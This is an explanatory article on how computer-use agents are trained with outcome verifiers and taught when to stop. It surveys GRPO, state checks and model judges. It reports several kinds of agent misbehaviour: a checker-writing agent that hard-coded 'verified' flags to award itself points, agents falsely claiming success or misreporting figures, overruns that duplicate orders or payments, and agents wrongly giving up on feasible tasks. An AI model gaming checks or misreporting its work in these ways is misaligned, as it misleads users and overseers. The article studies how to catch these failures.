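# Training computer-use agents with outcome verifiers, and teaching them when to stop

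## How a computer-use agent is trained and graded

A computer-use agent is an AI model that completes tasks in ordinary software by reading the screen and taking actions such as clicking and typing. Its main attraction is that it can in principle operate any software a person can. This is useful because much business software has no programming interface, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*. Developers usually start with a general model that handles text and images, then train it further on computer tasks. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a procedure decides whether it succeeded, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the behaviour in successful attempts more likely.

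This training works only if the verifier's verdicts are right often enough and the agent learns when a task is over as well as how to do it. Both are harder than they seem, even when the task is a small purchase.

### From screenshot to verdict

In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) told Holo3-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, to order one Basic logo package on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance services, and then stop. The model worked on a replica of the site, reset to the same state before every attempt. At each step, the model receives a screenshot of the current page and a short text history of its recent actions. It returns exactly one action: a click at given coordinates, typed text, a scroll, a key press, or `done()`. The replica carries out the action and sends the model a new screenshot. In a clean run, the model would click through the package page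 and the checkout, then return `done()` once the order confirmation was on screen.

That last action is the stop action, by which the agent ends the task. If the agent never takes it, a step limit ends the attempt. In their experiments on *OSWorld*, a widely used set of desktop tasks, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) allowed 15 steps and gave the agent two stop actions, DONE for a finished task and FAIL for an infeasible one. The step limit is a setting of the experiment, not part of the task. *VH-GPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for agents, states that the steps remaining are an allowance, not an estimate of how many the task still needs. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the starting state to the stop action or the step limit.

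An outcome verifier is any procedure that decides, after a rollout, whether the agent accomplished the task. Sahu and Pandey used a program that reads the replica's database and its log of changes, and ignores whatever the agent wrote about its own progress. This kind of verifier is a state check, though many papers call it an oracle. A model judge is an AI model that reads the recorded screenshots and actions instead. An inspecting verifier is a model judge that also gathers evidence by operating the environment the agent left behind, such as by opening a page or a file.

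The choice matters because a screen shows only part of a computer's state. In Hu and colleagues' formal description, the underlying state includes files, databases and application memory, and the agent sees only an observation of it. The database records whether exactly one order exists. The confirmation page is good evidence of this, but an agent or a judge can misread it.

Before any further training, the agent passed the Fiverr task in four of six attempts. Its typical mistake was to keep going after placing the correct order, and it sometimes placed another. After one such order, it wrote that the button was not visible and that it should scroll. It could make the purchase but did not recognize that it had already done so.

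### Outcome rewards and step rewards

Training requires a numerical verdict. An outcome reward comes only at the end of an attempt and is 1 for success or 0 for failure. A step reward scores each action.

Outcome rewards require only one judgement per attempt, and that judgement concerns the result the user cares about. But they carry little information. Hu and colleagues put typical attempts at 50 to 200 steps, all of which share a single score given at the end. When the agent buys a second logo, the outcome reward penalizes every click, including the correct ones that led to the first order.

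A step reward can separate the two. In part of their training, Sahu and Pandey give a score of 1 to a step that makes progress and 0 to any step after completion. But then something has to judge every step, and each judgement can be wrong. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* recommends a compromise in which the agent gets partial credit for milestones the verifier can recognise. Its reasoning is that penalising every step of a failed attempt can suppress useful habits, such as correct navigation before a later mistake.

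In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), scoring each step of a math solution worked better than scoring only the outcome under the same algorithm, which is some evidence that finer scoring helps. But a line of algebra is probably easier to score in isolation than a click, and outcome rewards remain the usual choice for computer use. Even a system that rewards each step may only be copying the outcome score to every step. For example, in *ComputerRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2026) give 1 to every correctly formatted action that contributes to a successful attempt and 0 to every action in a failed one.

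### How GRPO turns verdicts into updates

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is the commonest algorithm for this kind of online training. *DeepSeekMath* introduced it for mathematical problems. The idea is to compare each attempt with other attempts at the same task, which removes the need for a second model that predicts how well an attempt ought to go. The agent makes a group of attempts, the verifier gives each one a reward, and the advantage of an attempt is

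advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the agent tries the logo order eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, about 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. The update makes the actions in the two successful attempts more probable and those in the six failures less probable. To keep the change small, the algorithm uses clipping to remove the benefit of moving any output's probability too far in one update, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

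| Successes in eight attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none | none |

The rarer result gets the larger weight. Standard GRPO also gives every step of an attempt the same signal, a limitation that *VeriGate* (2026) tries to fix. *CUA-SWE* (2026), which applies GRPO to agents that repair software, describes the same property more favourably, saying that one successful repair supervises the whole sequence of actions that led to it.

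This blunt signal can still teach an agent to stop. Suppose that in the row with seven successes, the one failure bought a second logo. The clicks that lead to the first order appear in all eight attempts, so they get seven small positive pushes and one large negative one, which roughly cancel. The extra clicks appear only in the failure, so they get only the negative push. The stop action after the first order appears only in the successes, so it gets only positive pushes. In practice, attempts differ in their screens and lengths, so the pushes cancel much less neatly, which is one reason training takes many groups.

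If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing from the group. This is a serious problem for hard tasks. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about two groups out of three, compared with about one in seventeen at a 30% success rate. These figures are consistent with Amazon AGI Lab's advice to concentrate on tasks that the agent currently completes roughly 30 to 70% of the time. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt. *VH-GPO* tries to make groups in which every attempt fails useful for training. A teacher model takes over partway through a failed attempt and hands control back at a point from which the agent can finish alone.

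The same limit applies to stopping. If the agent never issues `done()` on the right screen, GRPO has no correct ending to reinforce.

### Imitating only the attempts that passed

In a simpler method, the developer keeps only the attempts that the verifier accepted and trains the model to reproduce their actions as if they were demonstrations. Researchers call this filtered behaviour cloning or rejection sampling fine-tuning. Of the eight logo orders above, the model would train on two, and the other six would be discarded. The model can also learn from a group of eight successes, which is useless to GRPO, but not from a group of eight failures.

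Imitation does not directly train the agent to avoid mistakes. An attempt that bought two logos is left out of the data, and the extra purchase becomes less likely only as the agent learns from more of the better examples.

Even so, *WebGym* (2026) used an update equivalent to this one to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on test tasks from 26.2% to 42.9%. Direct comparisons tend to favour methods that extract more information from each attempt. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO outperformed imitation of correct answers. On Android phones, *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reached 67.2% success with a method that selects individual actions by their estimated advantage, compared with 57.8% for filtered imitation.

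Many developers use both, with imitation first. *OpenWebRL* (2026) trains a small model to imitate a modest set of attempts by a stronger one, then runs GRPO in live browsers. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared different starting points and found the imitation stage important. The verifier already matters at this stage if it selects the attempts to imitate. *Weblica* (2026) built its imitation set of 51,700 attempts by keeping only those that a model judge had passed, and that judge agreed with human evaluators 88% of the time. If a judge accepts an attempt that stopped one click too soon, the model learns to do the same.

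### How endings go wrong

A premature stop ends the task before it is complete, for example when the agent fills in the order form and issues `done()` without submitting it. In an overrun, the agent keeps acting after the task is complete and sometimes undoes or duplicates the work. In a false success, the agent declares the task complete although it has failed. Many premature stops are also false successes, but so is a run in which the agent orders the wrong package and then stops promptly. An agent may also continue with an impossible task until the step limit, when it should have reported that the task could not be done.

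*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available measurement of how often this happens in everyday use. Eight blind people who use screen readers gave an agent 1,258 commands in 12 Windows applications during three weeks of their ordinary work. The agent ran on GPT-5, and the researchers later replayed the commands with four other models. GPT-5 did best, completing 52.5% of the commands. With every model, about a third of attempts were partial completions, in which the agent carried out at least one required step but did not finish the task.

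Termination failures made up 19.1% of those partial completions across the five models (410 of 2,148), and 17.6% for GPT-5 alone. Kodandaram and colleagues count an attempt as a termination failure if the agent stopped too early, continued without any meaningful change, or repeated an action instead of recognising that it was making no progress. In one Excel run, the agent created the new sheet the user had asked for but failed to signal `done` and kept creating sheets.

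The 410 cases are about 6.5% of all attempts. That is probably an undercount, because it leaves out attempts that made no valid progress, and the study classes a repeated loop without progress as an outright failure. The study also has a separate category for missed final actions. For example, an agent asked to save a Word file as a PDF opened the export option and chose PDF, but never clicked Save. If the agent then reports that it has finished, the user has no file and no warning. This may be the most troublesome outcome for someone who cannot check the screen. The study does not split the 19.1% into early and late stops, so it does not show which is more common.

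In *WebArena*, a benchmark of tasks on replica websites, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) told agents to stop if they believed a task was impossible. With this instruction, GPT-4 wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Removing it raised GPT-4's overall success rate from 11.70% to 14.41%, but lowered its success rate on impossible tasks from 77.78% to 44.44%. Although the model is old, the trade-off is general, since encouraging an agent to give up helps on impossible tasks and hurts on feasible ones.

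### History

Newer agents have surpassed the scores reported in this part, which are now mainly of historical interest. Earlier benchmarks often compared an agent's actions with a reference sequence, which penalised agents that reached the goal another way. WebArena checked the results instead. Zhou and colleagues wrote 812 tasks for working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, along with programs that queried the underlying data to check, for example, whether an order existed. GPT-4 graded free-form answers by comparing them with a reference. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of tasks, against 78.24% for people. *Environment Maps* (2026) compared custom checks in WebArena's original style with a later, repaired grading system and found that the custom checks had wrongly passed some tasks. In 2024, OSWorld extended the approach to whole desktops,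 with 369 tasks and 134 distinct evaluation functions. The best model completed 12.24% of tasks, against 72.36% for people.

Reinforcement learning with model judges soon followed. In DigiRL, Bai and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on up to 64 Android emulators at once, with Gemini 1.5 Pro judging each attempt. The judge's average error against human verdicts was 2.8%, and success rose from 17.7% after imitation of human demonstrations to the 67.2% mentioned above. Their formal statement of the problem ends an attempt once the agent accomplishes the task, so it doesn't include the agent's own decision to stop. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the shortage of training tasks. According to *AutoGLM* (2024), it rewrites failed tasks into simpler or more complicated ones, and a critic model filters the results before the next round. In a later comparison on a curated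 subset of WebArena, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reported that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a success rate of 20.6% after imitation and 38.8% with WebRL.

ComputerRL then brought end-to-end online training to the desktop at scale, running thousands of virtual machines in parallel and using rule-based state checks for the reward. Lai and colleagues first trained on more than 180,000 steps from other models' successful attempts, then alternated GRPO with further rounds of imitation. Their 9-billion-parameter agent reached 48.9% on OSWorld, but it could also call purpose-built programming interfaces, so that score is not purely a result of training. A stage-by-stage test on another model, Qwen2.5-14B, is more informative. That model scored 15.2% before training, 31.9% after the initial imitation, 42.0% after the first round of reinforcement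 learning and 45.8% at the end, so the initial imitation supplied slightly more than half of the gain.

### Who gives the verdict, and who learns to stop

One design question these systems leave open is who should give the verdict. State checks examine the result directly, but people have to write them. Nine people annotated OSWorld's tasks by hand, giving each task its own setup and evaluation script. *Weblica* uses a model judge because many web tasks are too open-ended for a program to grade. *VeriCUA* (2026) argues that a judge that sees only the recording may miss decisive evidence, such as the contents of a saved file, and favours verifiers that inspect the computer's state themselves. These inspections take time and money, which add up because training needs a verdict on every rollout.

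An agent must also learn when to stop. A developer can rely on the outcome reward to teach the agent which endings are good, or train the stop decision directly, for example by distillation, in which the agent imitates the action that a stronger model recommends. A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and add a completion gate, a check outside the agent that must approve the stop action before the task ends. These options are easy to combine. Sahu and Pandey grade finished tasks with a database check, and they use a separate model to give hints, act as a teacher, provide a reward and serve as the completion gate.

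## The case for grading by reading the software's state

A state check can read the result because the software already stores it. A program can look up the number of logo orders in the shop's database without interpreting screenshots.

A program also gives identical work the same score every time. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, a September 2026 report from the data company Scale AI, Shi, Sharma and colleagues gave their production model judge three byte-identical copies of one piece of work. The judge returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a program scored all three copies the same. This consistency is valuable under GRPO because, if a judge gives identical results different scores, training will favour one attempt over another for no reason.

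Some results don't appear on the screen. Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet formula that pads employee IDs to five digits. The cell displays 00042 whether the agent wrote a formula or typed the digits, so the grader has to read the cell's stored contents to tell which it did.

Finally, the agent's own account of its work can't influence a state check, because the check doesn't read it. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested the state checks of two benchmarks, AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps that agents operate through programming interfaces, and WorkArena, which consists of browser tasks in the business software ServiceNow. Abrich took runs that had completed the task, edited them to introduce errors, and recorded which ones still passed. Some of the edited runs did nothing and claimed success, and the checks rejected all of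 those. In total, the checks rejected 252 of the 261 runs edited to have missing or wrong work. The other nine were still correct, because the field that Abrich had left out already contained the right value by default.

The main drawback is labour. An expert needs hours to build one task and its check by hand, and training requires thousands of such tasks. The most developed solution is to have coding agents build the tasks and write the checks.

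### How CUA-Gym builds a task and its check

In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline that produces training tasks this way. Each task has an instruction, a starting state for the computer, and a reward function that reads the state the agent leaves behind and returns a number from 0 to 1. The three parts must be consistent with each other. No agent can succeed if the instruction mentions a file that the setup never created, and an agent that does succeed scores 0 if the reward function looks for the wrong filename.

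In the first step of the pipeline, a model writes the instruction and a longer context note. The note states what must exist before the agent starts and what the correct outcome is. To cover each application broadly, the model works through a tree of the application's features. The tree for the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc has 147 entries at its lowest level.

An orchestrating agent then starts two virtual machines and calls a second agent, the Generator. The Generator writes one script that creates the initial state on the first machine and another that creates the finished state on the second. In the spreadsheet tasks, for example, the second script writes the completed file directly instead of clicking through the software. This establishes what a correct result looks like, but not that an agent can reach it through the interface.

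A third agent, the Discriminator, writes the reward function. It reads the instruction, the context note and the two machines' states, but has no access to the Generator's scripts or working folder. It breaks the task into components and assigns each one a share of the score.

The orchestrator accepts the result only if both construction scripts run without errors, the reward function returns 0 on the initial state and 1 on the finished state, and the function's code uses no forbidden shortcuts, such as giving credit merely because a file exists. If any condition fails, the Discriminator writes a review and the Generator revises its scripts. The orchestrator discards the task after five unsuccessful rounds.

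Tasks that survive this loop go through a two-stage filter. In the first stage, models from different families vote on whether each task is clear, feasible and hard to cheat. This vote removed about 3,100 tasks. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each remaining task several times, and both the reward function and a separate model judge score every attempt. The filter drops tasks that Claude never solves and sends a task back for repair if the two scores differ too much. This stage removed another 1,278 tasks. The different kinds of verifier are easy to combine, as in this filter, where a model judge helps to find faults in the state checks.

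Real websites are poorly suited to this kind of training because they require logins, limit the number of requests and can't be reset. Coding agents therefore built 94 mock web applications, including imitations of Slack, Jira and Salesforce. Each has an interface that lets a program load a chosen state, read the current one or reset it. A read also returns a list of every field that has changed since the start, which gives the reward function an exact record to check. Each rollout has its own session, so thousands can run at once without interfering with each other. The mocks are less realistic than real websites, because they leave out logins, network delays and rare server failures.

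Wang and colleagues estimate that each accepted task costs about $0.11 for the models and $0.32 for the virtual machines. That comes to roughly $14,000 for the whole dataset, not counting the work of building the mock applications.

### Why one agent should not write both the answer and the test

When the same agent builds the finished state and writes its test, the test tends to repeat how the state was built instead of checking whether the task is complete. Giving the two jobs to separate agents can prevent this, as an example from Wang and colleagues shows. A task asked for two named scenarios in a workbook, one optimistic and one pessimistic, each with five values. In the first round, the Generator mistakenly stored the pessimistic values under both names. The Discriminator had worked out the expected values from the task, so its test gave the workbook only 0.65. The Generator then corrected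 the workbook, and the score rose to 1.

If one agent had instead made the mistake and then written a test to match its own workbook, the test would have returned 1 on the faulty answer and every condition in the loop would have held. During training, the test would have penalized an agent that entered the right optimistic values.

Access to the construction scripts can also lead the Discriminator to skip checks. In early prototypes with this access, it sometimes wrote code that simply set a variable such as `chart_verified` to true and then awarded the points.

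However, the Generator and the Discriminator are only partly separate. By default, both are instances of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both read the same instruction, context note and guide to the application. The separation stops one from copying the other's code, but both can still misread the task in the same way or rely on the same error in the context note.

### What training on these tasks achieved

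The final dataset has 32,112 tasks in 110 environments: 16 desktop applications and the 94 mock web applications. Wang and colleagues used 10,858 of the tasks to train two open Qwen3.5 models. In a supervised warm-up, the models learned to imitate 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They were then trained with reinforcement learning, using an algorithm closely related to GRPO with 16 attempts per task. Because the reward functions give partial credit, the models can learn from a group of attempts even if none fully succeeds.

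The table gives success rates on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld.

| Model | Before training | After warm-up | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.5% | about 53% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 62.2% | not reported | 72.6% |

The warm-up did not raise the smaller model's score, so reinforcement learning accounts for the whole 7.6-point gain. The warm-up may still have prepared the model for reinforcement learning, for instance by teaching it the format for actions, but there is no run without it for comparison. For the larger model, the 10.4-point gain can't be divided between the two stages. The smaller model's result differs from the ComputerRL experiment described earlier, where initial imitation supplied slightly more than half of the gain. The difference is probably because Qwen3.5 was much better at computer use before training began.

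More tasks also helped. Of the sets of 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, the largest produced the highest score, and its curve had not levelled off. The trained models also improved on WebArena, whose websites were not among the training environments. Each of the largest runs used only one random seed, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

These results are good evidence that checks written by coding agents are accurate enough to train on. Wang and colleagues did not run the same training with a model judge supplying the reward, so the results don't show whether state checks train better agents than model judges do.

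### Why passing the reference answer is not enough

*UI-Mate* (2026), a report from Tencent's Hy Frontier Team on an agent trained with similar tasks, states the basic requirement for a check as an equation:

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E\*) = 1

Here R is the check, E₀ is the initial state and E\* is a reference state in which the task is complete. The first half excludes tasks that are already done and checks that give full marks to anything. The second half excludes checks that would fail a correct answer.

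In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write checks for 222 tasks without showing them a reference answer. The researchers ran the checks on 4,993 hidden cases, some valid and some not. Depending on the model, the checks rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. On tasks graded by application state, they accepted 28% of valid solutions on average.

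In one banking task, the model wrote a list of permitted operations that omitted a harmless query the task allowed, so its check rejected all nine valid solutions. Across the nine models whose records Yin and colleagues analysed, checks that rejected everything caused 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections. Running such a check once on a reference answer would expose the fault.

But two states are only two points, and a check can be right about both and wrong about much in between. The employee ID task mentioned above comes from CUA-Gym, and Wang and colleagues print its full reward function. The raw IDs are in cells A2 to A6, and the agent must fill B2 to B6 with formulas that use the TEXT function to pad them. To test whether a formula refers to the right cell, the program looks for the characters "A2" in the formula in B2, "A3" in the formula in B3, and so on. But "A20" also contains "A2".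 Working through the code gives these scores:

| Formula in B2, with the same pattern down to B6 | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none (the initial state) | no | 0 |
| `=TEXT(A2,"00000")` (the reference state) | yes | 1 |
| `=TEXT(A20,"00000")`, then A30, A40, A50 and A60 | no, the cells are empty | 1 |
| `=IF(A2="","",TEXT(A2,"00000"))` | yes | 0.3 |

The check meets both parts of the requirement, but it gives full marks to a column that contains none of the IDs and 0.3 to one that works. An agent is unlikely to write the formula in the third row by accident. The formula in the fourth row leaves the result blank when there is no ID, which is ordinary spreadsheet practice, but it loses most of its marks because the program requires each formula to begin with TEXT.

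The same program also presses Ctrl+S before it opens the file, which is defensible here because the instruction never mentions saving. But an agent that stops without saving gets the same reward as one that saves first, so this task can't teach the agent to save before it issues `done()`.

*UI-Mate* acknowledges the general problem that the reference answer and the check "can share a semantic blind spot". It therefore uses the two required scores as a first screen before other tests.

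### One wrong number

Shi and colleagues present the most serious evidence against generated checks. They used coding models to generate 603 checks for professional office work, and all 603 gave the reference answers a score of 1.0. They then took deliverables from 38 tasks and corrupted the most important number in each, an error that would make the document useless to a client.

None of the corrupted documents failed overall. In 25 of the 38 cases, the score stayed at 1.0. In the other 13, a check on an individual item caught the error, but the total score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

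The 25 unchanged scores are a problem of coverage, and another CUA-Gym example shows how this happens. The agent must copy 50 expenses from a PDF into a spreadsheet, add formulas that verify the conversions into dollars, and highlight the rows with discrepancies. The printed reward function counts the rows, headers, formulas and highlighted rows, and checks for a summary sheet and a pie chart. It never compares the amounts with the PDF, so a spreadsheet with 50 wrong amounts and any six yellow rows could score 1.0. This task is in the released dataset, so it had passed both the vote and the trial attempts. Trial attempts can reveal a gap like this only if the model happens to make that mistake.

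The other 13 cases result from averaging. If a financial memo is graded on 40 equally weighted items, a wrong profit figure lowers the score by 2.5 percentage points, the same as a wrong font. A memo with the wrong profit could then score 0.975, while the other attempts in its group have the right profit but average 0.9 because of formatting faults. GRPO would reinforce the attempt with the wrong profit.

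Scale's test covers 38 tasks from one company's pipeline, so it doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere. In Abrich's results on AppWorld and WorkArena, where people wrote the checks, none of the planted wrong values passed, which suggests that checks can avoid missing errors of this kind.

### Changes that nobody asked for

The same human-written checks also missed some duplicate actions. One AppWorld task asks the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who have not paid their share of a work dinner. Abrich repeated the last request, so one person received it twice, and the run still passed because the check matches requests to people without counting the requests. Duplicates passed in all three versions of this task and in all three versions of another, in which the agent adds songs to a queue.

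WorkArena failed in another way. A script on the page is supposed to raise a flag if the agent changes a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which clears the flag. When the check ran once after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which the agent had filled in an extra field.

A duplicate payment request is an overrun, like a second logo order. If the run with the duplicate gets the same reward as the clean run, training doesn't discourage the duplicate. In AppWorld's own baseline tests, agents issued the same payment request twice in 29 failed runs. But Abrich designed the edits after reading the checks' code, so the experiment shows that the checks have gaps, not how often agents make errors that the checks miss.

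State checks of this kind also examine only the end result. Wang and colleagues concede that theirs can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence of actions that ends in the same state.

### All-or-nothing scores and rejected routes

Other checks are too strict. Shi and colleagues criticise two tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop workflows. In the first, the agent reads emails, finds an approval letter among decoys and compiles a checklist across ten files. The checking program then makes a single comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1, so an agent that gets almost everything right scores no higher than one that does nothing. One of the strongest models gets 0 on this task, while two weaker models get 1.

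In the second task, the agent has to schedule a meeting by email and calendar. According to Shi and colleagues, an agent that schedules it by a slightly different route, or with slightly different formatting or timing, also gets 0. Some of this strictness may be right, since a meeting at the wrong time is an error. But a check that accepts only the route its author expected trains the agent to copy that route.

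The first criticism applies more to that task than to the benchmark as a whole. *OSWorld 2.0* gives partial credit for an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, and it scores the final state, so the agent doesn't have to reach the checkpoints in a fixed order. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports both the share of tasks with a perfect score and the average partial score.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a misplaced comma counts as a failed task. Partial credit avoids this but brings back the averaging problem, because an agent that failed the task can score as high as one that made only a trivial mistake.

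### Repairing the checks

Shi and colleagues propose to deal with this using hard gates, which are pass-or-fail tests on core facts. A deliverable that fails any gate scores 0, and one that passes them all can still earn partial credit on the detailed items. In the memo example, the attempt with the wrong profit would score 0 instead of 0.975, while the attempts with formatting faults would still score 0.9. However, a faulty gate does more damage than a faulty item. If the gate rejects "$1.2m" because it expects "1,200,000", a perfect memo scores 0.

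Every check, including gates, therefore needs testing on more than the reference answer. Shi and colleagues recommend corruption tests, which change an important value in a correct answer and confirm that the score drops. *UI-Mate* similarly alters a successful state into a plausible but wrong one, which the check should reject, and also constructs a different valid solution, which the check should accept. In the employee ID task, these two cases would be the formulas that refer to A20 and the ones that begin with IF. A task enters *UI-Mate*'s training set only if there is evidence that its check handles both kinds of case correctly, and failed checks go back for repair.

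*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which builds long workflows by joining shorter ones, found a related fault in its generated checks. The checks mainly tested whether a run's outputs agreed with one another, so a run could pass with figures that were consistent but wrong. The remedy was to tie the expected values to a reference run, then corrupt values of different types and record which errors no check caught.

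Verifiers need separate tests for unrequested changes, and adding them can be a small fix. Abrich added one line to each of the two faulty AppWorld checks, requiring the exact number of new payment requests or songs. The revised checks rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. CUA-Gym's mock applications already list every changed field, so a reward function could also penalise changes that the task doesn't call for, although the paper's sample code only adds points for expected ones.

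All these tests depend on someone, or some model, thinking of the right corruption, and human authors can miss it too. When Yin and colleagues audited the existing checks behind 267 benchmark tasks, they excluded 45 tasks for defects. In 35 of those, the program counted skipped tests as passes. Still, a fault in a program is easier to fix than a fault in a model's judgement, because once someone finds it, they can correct the code, rerun it on every stored result and know that the same error will not return.

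Some requirements are hard to check this way. A program can confirm that an email exists and went to the right person, but it can't easily judge whether the email's tone suits the occasion or whether an edited photograph looks right. *OSWorld 2.0* uses programs wherever they work, but still relies on a model for 11.53% of its total score. The model answers yes-or-no questions from a checklist.

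## The case for model judges that read the recorded run

A model judge needs only the instruction and a recording of the run, so it can assess an email's tone or an edited photograph. It can therefore grade most real tasks, for which nobody has written a check. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) adds that hand-written checks can't grade old recordings, because the environment the checks would read is gone.

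Live websites are the clearest example. A developer who trains an agent on someone else's online shop can't query its database to count the orders or reset the site between attempts. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a report on Microsoft's small browser agents, says that this lack of access may make fully programmatic checks infeasible. Prices and dates also change, so a program that checks for last week's price will reject today's correct answer. A judge can instead compare the answer with the price on the agent's screen.

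Fixed tests also work poorly when several results would satisfy the user. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to book a restaurant table through resy.com. If the agent uses OpenTable instead, a program that looks for a Resy booking returns 0, although many users would be happy. A judge can consider what the user mainly wanted, but two judges may disagree about what that was. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that a pass or fail based on the final state is too coarse for open-ended tasks, because it ignores partial progress and whether the task was feasible.

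There is also direct evidence that a judge's verdicts can train good agents. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained agents with GRPO in three domains, using two base models and changing only the reward. Agents trained on its judge's reward scored 3.3 percentage points higher on test tasks than agents trained on rule-based checks, a gap of about 2.9 standard errors. The rule-trained agents did better on the training tasks when scored by those same rules, so they may have learned some of the checks' quirks. But the judge's reward was finer-grained, so part of the gap on test tasks may come from partial credit.

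### How the Universal Verifier grades a run

Rosset and colleagues built a judge for web tasks called the Universal Verifier. First, a model reads only the instruction and writes a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a set number of points. In early versions, a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the run, and it tended to produce criteria that the agent had already met. Writing the rubric before the model has access to the run prevents this.

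A rubric can also include criteria the user never asked for. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, then find songs by its performers on Spotify. An older rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify. The run earned 5 out of 9 points and failed, but without those three criteria it earned 5 out of 6 and passed.

The criteria should be independent, so that the agent doesn't lose points twice for one mistake. In another run, the agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys has the longest surname. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, and lost points for that choice but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. Some criteria are conditional. If the user wants the price of a window seat and there are no flights that day, the price criterion isn't counted in the total. Rosset and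 colleagues attribute roughly half of the verifier's improvement during development to better rubrics.

Next, the verifier scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant to each. Suppose the agent has to buy the face wash that a magazine recommends. The magazine's page is evidence that the agent chose the right product, and the checkout page is evidence that it bought it. A judge given only the last few screenshots would miss the magazine's page, and one given all of them at once may overlook it.

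The verifier then scores the run against the rubric twice, once from the agent's text and actions alone and once with the screenshots. A difference in the scores can reveal something the agent made up or misread. If the agent's text conflicts with the screenshots, the screenshots take precedence. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the page it had opened showed 2.8%.

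A separate pass checks for unrequested side effects, since a rubric written in advance can't list everything that might go wrong. One user asked only for a comparison of shipping options for a coolant sensor, but the agent added the sensor to the cart. A second logo order would be the same kind of error, and the pass could catch it if it left some trace in the recording.

Finally, the verifier returns two verdicts. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task:

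process score = points earned ÷ points available on the criteria that apply

The outcome verdict is a yes or no to the question of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Process and outcome scores can differ when an agent hits a login wall. It may find the correct product but be unable to add it to the cart because the site requires an account and it has no login details. If it reports the problem clearly, it gets full process credit because it did nothing wrong, but the outcome is still a failure because the cart is empty. An agent that gives up after one failed attempt also loses process points, while one that delivers a correct result through another source can pass on both.

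The verifier makes 65 model calls to judge a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, though many of them can run at the same time. It also took an expert three weeks to develop and contains about 2,000 lines of prompts. But that work covers web tasks in general, while a state check has to be written for each new task.

### How well it agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, two sets of runs with human labels for both process and outcome. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators labelled another 106, with at least two people per run. All the runs came from Fara-7B, an earlier Microsoft browser agent.

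When judging outcomes, the verifier accepted 1% of the failed runs in the first set and 8% in the second, and rejected 32% and 31% of the successful ones, respectively. It is therefore strict, but both kinds of error mislead training.

The usual measure of agreement between two graders is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

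A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The verifier matched the human outcome labels on 81% of the first set and 88% of the second, but its kappa was lower on the second set (0.58, against 0.64 on the first) because roughly five out of six runs in that set failed. Two graders who both answer "fail" most of the time will often agree by chance. The reported figures imply a chance agreement of 0.714 on the second set, which gives a kappa of (0.88 − 0.714) ÷ (1 − 0.714), or 0.58.

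The outside annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57, and the verifier agreed with them at 0.58, so Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. However, the annotators gave the labels behind the 0.58 after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. Against their earlier, independent labels, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators, and it rejected 62% of the runs those labels marked as successful.

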